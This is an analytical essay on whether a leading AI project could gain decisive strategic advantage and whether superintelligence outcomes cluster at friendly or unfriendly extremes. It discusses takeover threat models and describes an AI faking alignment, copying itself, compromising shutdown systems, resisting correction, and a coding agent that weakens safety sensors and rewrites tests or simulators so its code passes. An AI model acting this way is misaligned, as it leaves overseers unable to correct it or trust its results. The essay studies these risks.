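The holder of even a very large lead in AI still has to turn it into control over everyone else. That takes a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in 2014 as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

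The holder of a decisive advantage could create a singleton, but an advantage can be decisive even if its holder never does so. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), Bostrom's 2014 book adds that a singleton is strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination.

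For the first superintelligence to settle the future, four things have to happen:

1. One project gets far ahead of the others.
2. The lead gives it military, economic or political control over its rivals.
3. Whoever directs the superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, decides to use that control.
4. The rivals fail to catch up or interfere in time.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect automated AI research to widen the leader's advantage and the leader's AI to design new weapons, such as huge drone swarms, missile defenses and cyberattacks that prevent retaliation. They think the leader could then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. One supporter, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

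### How far ahead leading projects have been

Bostrom compared the dates at which rival countries acquired important technologies and found that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. Lags varied a lot even between the same two countries:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
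| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

How much a lead matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasts a week, a project that is three months ahead will finish before its closest rival begins. If it lasts ten years, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts for some intermediate period, a rival may have begun its own takeoff but still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

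AI probably belongs to the middle case. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that early writers imagined a program that could rewrite itself within hours or weeks, whereas language models need long training runs, so their takeoff would take months to years at best. That is about as long as the historical lags, so history by itself doesn't settle whether the leader would finish alone.

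### Whether a gradual takeoff could be enough

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could dominate even if takeoff is gradual. Some people think a gradual takeoff rules this out, because many projects would advance together and share ideas through trade and spying. Kokotajlo accepted a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the transition will resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project could take over the world.

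In chess ratings, a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guesses that if countries were rated this way, there were several times in the past 300 years when the strongest country was at least 400 points ahead of the whole world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He infers that a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

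Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to do better, because a company leaks less than an entire economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produced 100 important ideas a year during the Industrial Revolution, so that a thirty-year lead was worth 3,000 ideas. At ten times the speed, a three-year lead is also worth 3,000 ideas. But a company that built up a three-year lead at the old speed has only 300, a tenth of the lead it needs. Once everyone speeds up, its rivals can produce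 that many in less than four months.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters three seconds ahead, the distance between them grows but the lead remains three seconds. If the leading project gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, then in this comparison a strong wind is pushing both cars. The distance grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

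Even with the correction, the leader could still dominate, but it must produce a large share of the world's progress itself and keep it secret. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Christiano thought a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but did not expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company doesn't have to fight its government if it can gain control of that government, for example through lobbying.

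### Turning a lead into control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that there may be no level of AI that lets its holder dominate everyone below it, including those just one level behind. Believers in a decisive advantage often seem to imagine that such a level exists. If successive levels of AI are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a country with level-30 AI might easily defeat one with level 15 and still be unable to dominate one with level 29.

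The required gap also depends on the leader's size. Christiano calculated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would produce only about $10 trillion a year, a modest part of the world's output. AI companies have since grown much larger. Anthropic, which recently spent at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, would reach the same $10 trillion with a 250-fold increase in productivity. One commenter on Grace's post objected that nobody needs to outproduce the whole world, because overpowering its main armed forces would be enough.

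Nuclear weapons are probably the largest obstacle. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and it would have to stop nuclear-armed states from threatening retaliation. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists ways to remove that threat:

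- kill the rival's leaders before they can give the order;
- destroy all of the rival's missiles and submarines in a first strike;
- shoot down the missiles that remain, or shelter the population from them.

Superintelligence might make each of these easier. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report worries that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or enable missile defenses to stop every incoming missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rivals could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A first strike has to work almost perfectly, and a country can hardly rehearse one against a real opponent, so a leader would take an enormous risk even with much better technology.

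Weapons also have to be built in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so manufacturing could delay the leader for years.

*Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, objects more generally that better AI has to provide a particular competitive advantage, and that its owner then needs a "theory of victory", an account of how that advantage will defeat an opponent who resists. Such theories include dominance, denial (keeping opponents from reaching their own goals) and cooperation. CSET expects AI's effect to be decisive in some applications, but only substantial, negligible or even harmful in others. A lead may also be too small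 and brief to provide many decisive advantages.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, similarly count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organizations. A country could build the best model and still lose those races.

These objections are strongest against a lead like those of the past. A true superintelligence could work out a theory of victory itself and might not need its own army. In the discussion of Grace's post, one commenter cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that disease had weakened those empires and that many local people had joined the invaders. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also use allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans. His argument makes conquest by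 a small group more plausible, but Cortés and Pizarro faced opponents who knew almost nothing about them.

### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. Some senior officers and intellectuals wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower later rejected the idea, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." In 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly to an international agency under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union refused because the American side could outvote it at the United Nations.

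It isn't clear that the American advantage was decisive. The early arsenal was small, and the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry to Germany. But the episode shows that a country can have a large lead in an extremely powerful weapon for four years without deciding the future.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. People and governments avoid large gambles, follow moral rules and worry about unexpected results. They also have reason to fear one another. If sixty of a hundred conspirators can seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. An AI that acts as a single agent doesn't have this problem, and might accept a high risk of failure for a chance to control the world.

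An AI might not act as a single agent, however. Grace points out that copies of one system could together be far more capable than humanity without being on the same side, because different owners would direct them, as usually happens when a company sells its technology widely.

Under the definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an actor has a decisive advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. A weapon that could kill 99% of humanity might therefore give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would probably be unwilling to use it. A treaty that put all advanced AI under one international project could also create a decisive advantage, without violence.

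### Theft and sabotage

Rivals who fall behind can steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of computer security, of which only the highest protects against a major operation by a powerful state. In 2025, people generally put the leading AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. A state that stole a model's weights, the numbers that define it, would have an equally good model if it had the chips and skill to run it. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers that a leading model gives to ordinary customers.

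A single theft would put the thief level with the leader only briefly. If the leader were improving very fast, a copy of its AI that took two months to steal and install would be well out of date by the time it ran. The leader could also use its AI to improve its security, although AI would help attackers too.

Rivals can also attack the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) expect states to prevent one another from building a superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to overt cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. If every government expected this, none would try to get far ahead, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage.

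Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several weaknesses in the idea:

- If projects become very secure against spies and cyberattacks, only missiles remain, and using them could start a nuclear war.
- A government might wrongly believe that a rival was hiding a project and attack an ordinary data center.
- Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers build advanced AI without huge data centers, which leaves fewer obvious targets.
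- Both sides have to understand the threat and believe it.

Some analysts conclude that deterrence might slow AI development for a while but is unlikely to stop it for good. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack.

Governments would risk a war by sabotaging a data center only if they believed the second premise, that the first superintelligence could dominate them. So the more widely people believe the premise, the more likely rivals are to act early and prevent it from coming true. Katzke and Futerman add that a leader could avoid provoking an attack only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win. A project that needs enormous data centers is unlikely to stay secret.

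Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely, and that no human group would then hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it does not count against the second premise, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers might hold the advantage itself.

### A game between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when two states would choose to race. Each state either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. The result depends on five variables:

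- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, with 0 for equal states.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build a superintelligence.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states pay.
- s is the probability that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

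When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ). With σ = 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, which raises the racing state's probability of winning from 50% to 82% if the two states are otherwise equal.

The formulas give the following expected payoffs to one of two equal states when the winner takes everything (W = 1):

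| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

If losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if they both paused. At C = 3, each state does best by copying its rival, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. At C = 10, each does better by pausing whatever its rival does. For equal states, the best strategy changes from racing to copying at about C = 1.6, and from copying to pausing at about C = 8.9.

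A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With W = 0.7, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, to 0.8 and 2.2 when σ = 0.2 and W = 1. When the gap is large (Δ = 0.3, with σ = 0.1), the frontrunner is so likely to win that it always prefers to pause, but the laggard races unless C is above 3.9, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

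"Pause" in this model means something closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence and wins. The game also has only one round and ends when somebody wins. Because W is an assumption, the model cannot show whether a superintelligence would dominate. It shows how much believing that it would dominate matters, since the closer W is to 1, the worse states must expect a loss of control to be before they stop racing.

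In the simplest model that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, racing alone is worth 4 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 3, so racing is always the better choice. When they lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage is less likely than racers assume, a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China would sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the highest growth. Powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike make the conflict worse, while shared risks such as misuse or misalignment could make cooperation possible.

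RAND's advice to the American government treats the question as open. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, a RAND strategy paper lists five main uncertainties, including whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage. If someone can, and the United States is confident of keeping its lead, going it alone may make sense. If AI spreads too easily, nobody will be able to dictate terms to the world. RAND therefore recommends spending money now to keep many options available. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also at RAND, put avoiding disaster and preserving long-term choices ahead of winning the race.

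### The race in 2026

No developer had a decisive advantage in late 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, and that OpenAI released its own later the same day. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. At least two companies could therefore solve one of the hardest problems in theoretical computer science at about the same time.

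Release dates are only a rough measure of a lead, because a company can withhold a result until a rival publishes. News of a rival's work also helps followers, as the rumors behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort did.

Models that anyone can download are further behind, but still not by much. The best of them trailed by six or seven months in cybersecurity, which is a factor of three or four in effective compute if that grows tenfold a year. It is hard to see how a company could conquer the world with such a lead, especially when another company is roughly level with it.

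Governments can also overrule the leaders, so the company with the best AI may matter less than the state that can give it orders. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Bostrom had expected governments to go further and nationalize any project that seemed close to a takeoff.

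China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues. Present gaps therefore don't show how fast either country could move if its government made superintelligence a priority, or how much its developers would then keep secret.

All this evidence comes from a period of fairly gradual progress, when a few months made little difference. A government can withdraw a model from customers once it knows the model is dangerous, but a company could go through most of its takeoff using models it never releases. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and if progress were hyperbolic, a small lead could become very large in less time.

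## Whether every superintelligence is either friendly or unfriendly

If one superintelligence does gain control over everyone else, the argument depends on its third premise, that every superintelligence is either friendly or unfriendly. For the argument to work, this has to mean that outcomes cluster at two extremes, one very good and one very bad. If "unfriendly" only means "not friendly", the premise is trivially true, but we can't infer from it how bad an unfriendly system would be.

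### Where the distinction comes from

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people without harming them. The definition covers only behavior, so a Friendly AI need not feel anything like human friendship. One of his short summaries of the aim includes "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

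This early definition allowed for degrees. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, calls an AI Friendly if its actions are beneficial "on the whole", and gives the machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of the opposite. Yudkowsky asked whether the word should mean sufficiently Friendly or maximally Friendly, and expected twenty futurists to give twenty different answers. But he also wrote that success and failure could both have arbitrarily large consequences, depending on how powerful the AI is, which makes it natural to think only of the extremes.

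The two-outcome view later became common among people who expect superintelligence. It holds that either people fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or they succeed and use AI to solve all their other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the view this way and rejects it.

### The case for two outcomes

The case begins with the claim that human values have many parts. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people want for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, no single page of code could express that list. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* imagines minds that lack just one part of human values. A mind with no dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience forever. Another might keep making real discoveries with nobody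 conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would ruin the future, but not that every omission would.

The next step in the argument is that a powerful optimizer sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out, because the same matter and energy could be used for something the goal includes. Even a small error in the goal can cause this, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a simple model. Suppose an agent gets 20 points for reaching its real goal but then needs about a hundred steps to get back into position, for an average of roughly 0.2 points a step. If the designer also gives it 1 point for each step it spends at a useful stopping place along the way, the agent scores highest by staying there forever.

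Finally, an unfriendly system would stop people from correcting it, since it could not achieve its goal if they replaced that goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this danger seriously even though they reject the two-outcome view. They describe how a misaligned AI could pretend to be aligned during training and later copy itself or compromise the systems meant to shut it down.

A friendly system with small flaws might produce only a middling future, so the two-way split also requires a reason to expect those flaws to be corrected. Yudkowsky's ideal Friendly AI would correct its own flaws, even if all its programmers had been wrong about what is friendly. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more practical version, in which AI systems aligned well enough to work honestly on alignment would make their successors better aligned, and so on. Badly misaligned systems would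 make little progress or sabotage the work. If that is right, middling systems tend to move toward one extreme or the other.

### Ten goods

When 100 units of resources are divided among ten goods, the total value depends heavily on how the values of the goods combine. One measure of the total is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten amounts, which treats every good as essential. Another is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, which lets more of one good make up for less of another, with each extra unit of a good adding less than the last.

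| How the optimizer divides 100 units | Geometric mean | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to each good | 10 | 31.6 |
| Nothing to one good, 11.1 to each of the others | 0 | 30 |
| Nothing to five goods, 20 to each of the others | 0 | 22.4 |
| Everything to one good | 0 | 10 |
| 1 to one good, 11 to each of the others | 8.7 | 30.8 |
| 0.01 to one good, 11.1 to each of the others | 5.5 | 30.1 |

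Ignoring one good destroys all value by the first measure and about 5% by the second. Human values are probably a mixture of the two. A future without conscious experience seems worthless however much knowledge its machines collect, while a future without music would be poorer but could still be very good. The two-outcome premise is therefore more plausible for some omissions than for others.

The last row is a problem for the premise even if every good is essential. A system that gives the tenth good one ten-thousandth of its resources keeps more than half of the value. All the value is lost only if the system gives that good nothing, or almost nothing. If the system's only goal is paperclips, both measures give zero, so how values combine matters only if the system's goals include some of the ten goods.

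### When an omission is catastrophic

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot that changes a world with limited resources and whose goal mentions only some of the features people care about. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned feature ends up at its lowest possible level. They point out that this outcome may not be bad. For it to become arbitrarily bad, two more conditions must hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an unmentioned feature must be able to fall low enough.

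In the ten-goods example, no good can fall below zero, which limits the damage. Suppose instead that the tenth good can go into debt, as a natural environment might when pollution builds up. Each unit of debt frees one unit for the other nine goods but reduces total value by one. With d units of debt, the second measure becomes

3 × √(100 + d) − d.

This is 30 with no debt, 21.5 with 10 units and −57.6 with 100. The optimizer counts only the first term, so it keeps adding debt. Ignoring one good can therefore be catastrophic even when other goods could have made up for its absence.

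*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will usually cause a catastrophe. In its example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns rewards for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety sensors trigger a shutdown, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. People could close this loophole once they noticed it, but they could not list every loophole in advance. An incompetent agent would do much less harm because it would rarely get a code change accepted.

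Marklund and colleagues also calculate how much information about human preferences a safe goal must contain. In their simplest case, the minimum number of bits is

(1/a) × [V × log₂(V/p) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − p))].

- p is the share of outcomes that are acceptable.
- a is the probability that any particular outcome is achievable.
- V is the required probability of an acceptable result.

If p is one in a thousand, a is one in a million and V is one half, the minimum is only about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more, because describing even one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and a safe goal might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first is impossible.

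But the theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good doesn't help the agent judge any other. An extended version lets the agent generalize perfectly within fixed groups of outcomes, but not at all between groups. People generalize much more flexibly, and language models learn from text that contains a lot about what people value. The real requirement could therefore be much smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

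Research on optimizing imperfect measures also finds that the result depends on the details. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimizing hard for an imperfect measure can be useful, useless or harmful. Optimization keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the measurement error, but if extreme errors are more common, the highest-scoring options are mostly mistakes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when both kinds of extreme are rare, the type of result is the same whether or not the error is related to the goal. It is unclear which of these cases would apply to a superintelligence.

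### A system that obeys a few people

An AI could do what its owners want and still be terrible for everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the risk of human takeover. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials who can change sides. If loyal machines did their jobs, the dictator would no longer need that support. Someone could also take over a military that already relied on AI, for example by hiding secret instructions in its systems. The regime might last a very long time, because it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

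If a defender of the premise calls such a system unfriendly, the label then covers two problems that need different solutions. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it escapes human control, but also makes it more useful to a dictator.

How bad the result would be also depends on who is in charge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the possibility that powerful people, under good conditions, would come to understand what is truly valuable and want to bring it about. Even a global dictatorship could then have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. This assumption is very optimistic about dictators, but if it is even partly true, the same obedient AI could lead to very different futures depending on who controls it.

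### Several powers at once

If several powers keep each other in check, the outcome depends on how they interact as well as on what each one wants. *Superintelligence 17* summarizes Bostrom's account of a world with cheap artificial workers, strong property rights and little regulation. Human wages fall to about the cost of the machines, which may be too little to live on. All income goes to the owners of capital, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. If every new being, including each copy of a program, receives resources from a common pool, the population grows until resources run short.

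All the AIs in such a world could be faithful to their owners, but whether most people live well would still depend on taxes, ownership and rules about copying. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the summary quotes, is less pessimistic about wages. He expects machines to make some people very rich, and those people to pay others for personal services.

One reply is that sufficiently advanced AIs could make binding agreements and act as a single system with a compromise goal, and the two-outcome premise might then apply to that goal. But a compromise gives some weight to each party's values, and in the ten-goods example a small weight preserves a lot. Sharing power helps much less if no party cares about anything humans value.

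### Losing influence without a takeover

Humanity might also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI becomes cheaper and better at nearly every job, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

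People might try to use politics to protect their economic position, but companies could spend their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities.

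*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would gradually lose power if developers had solved alignment. People would still own capital, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned. A few dozen people would run the leading states and AI companies, and honest AI advisers could warn them in time for them to cooperate. The post guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also expects people to have more time to respond than in a sudden takeover.

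The objection is not enough to defend the two-outcome premise, because the post accepts that the same process could leave a small elite in control without anyone planning it. The objection also depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that serves a company well will help it compete, even if competition among companies gradually makes most people powerless.

### Surviving in a disappointing future

Futures without a catastrophe may also differ enormously in value. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, illustrates this with an example in which we have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future we get if we avoid it is worth 10% of the best one we could achieve. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

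Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and a restored natural world. It then lists flaws that such a society could still have. The society might treat conscious digital beings as property, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or stay in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy with happy lives. Forethought suggests that the value of a future may be the product of many such factors. If there were ten factors and each reached 80% of its best possible level, the future would have only about 11% of the best possible value. Reaching half would require about 93% on each factor.

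Ten percent of the best is an extreme valuation here, because Forethought defines amounts of value by the gambles that would be worth taking. If the common-sense utopia is worth 10% of the best future, it would be better to give it up for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble, and for them the common-sense utopia is close enough to the best to count as a friendly outcome. Forethought admits that its view is not intuitively obvious. But for anyone who accepts it, most of the value at stake may depend on differences between futures that the two-outcome premise groups together.

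### Near misses and small mercies

Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. Marklund and colleagues mainly discuss catastrophes in which almost everything of value is lost, but note that an agent that maximized the exact opposite of what people want could do far worse. A system with a random goal would probably have no reason to cause suffering, but one with an almost correct goal might, for example if it learned to create conscious beings but misunderstood what makes their lives good.

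An AI's goal could even be reversed. In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the reward while a language model was learning from human ratings, and the model learned to write what the raters liked least. The mistake did little harm, but it shows a system can learn what people value and then pursue the opposite. Partial success at alignment could therefore be worse than complete failure. MacAskill takes such risks seriously and gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness. He still suspects that improving good futures usually matters more, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate horrors, but he is far from certain.

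An unfriendly system might also leave humanity alone if it had even a slight preference for human survival. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could use all the rest would give up almost nothing by letting people keep Earth's share.

But a completely indifferent system has no such preference. The Earth is also a convenient source of materials, and people might build a rival system, so sparing people could mean giving up much more than sunlight. If the system did spare humanity, people might live comfortably in a kind of nature reserve, with no say over anything outside it. That would be a terrible loss compared with what humanity could have achieved, but much better than extinction.

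### A system that people can still correct

The strongest counterexample to the premise may be a system whose goal is incomplete but which lets people change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such a robot can keep making the world better if three conditions hold:

- People regularly update the goal so that it covers the features that matter most at the time.
- The robot reduces other features only when this helps it achieve its goal.
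- The world changes slowly enough for people to react.

If the robot can also leave the unmentioned features unchanged, the process eventually reaches the best possible state. The goal is incomplete at every stage, and pursuing it would eventually be disastrous if people stopped updating it. If the robot can't leave the unmentioned features unchanged, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

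All this requires a robot that does not interfere with the updates. Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that people could not control an advanced AI by force, so the AI would have to accept correction willingly. But a system that accepts any correction also accepts bad ones, and a small group in charge of the updates could use it to take power.

Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting how hard a system pursues its goal, for instance by keeping its behavior close to that of an earlier, safe version. They prove that the right limit can give better results than no AI help, even when the system's goal is very imperfect. However, a limited system cannot do everything a superintelligence could.

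### What current models suggest

Today's models are neither wholly friendly nor wholly unfriendly. They do much useful work, but Marklund and colleagues mention reports of coding agents that changed the tests meant to check their code to get better scores. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite early experiments in which language models seemed to fake signs of alignment in pursuit of long-run goals.

Behavior can also depend on whether a model works alone or with others. In the sepsis experiment, teams gave up more safety than single agents running the same model, so a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team.

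A superintelligence might inherit this unevenness if developers build it with similar methods. It would have learned a lot about human values from text, which makes a goal as alien as maximizing paperclips less likely. Today's models are weak enough that people can usually notice their failures and retrain them, but a more capable system could hide its failures. It could also settle the conflicts among its tendencies by adopting a single goal, which might be good or bad. And it would face many situations unlike any in its training, where its good behavior might not carry over.

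Partial alignment could still lead to an extreme outcome. A system that behaves well in 99.9% of cases would make about a thousand bad decisions in every million. Most of those would be harmless in a chatbot, but a single one might cause a catastrophe in a system that controls weapons, laboratories and power grids, if people could no longer step in and reverse the decision.
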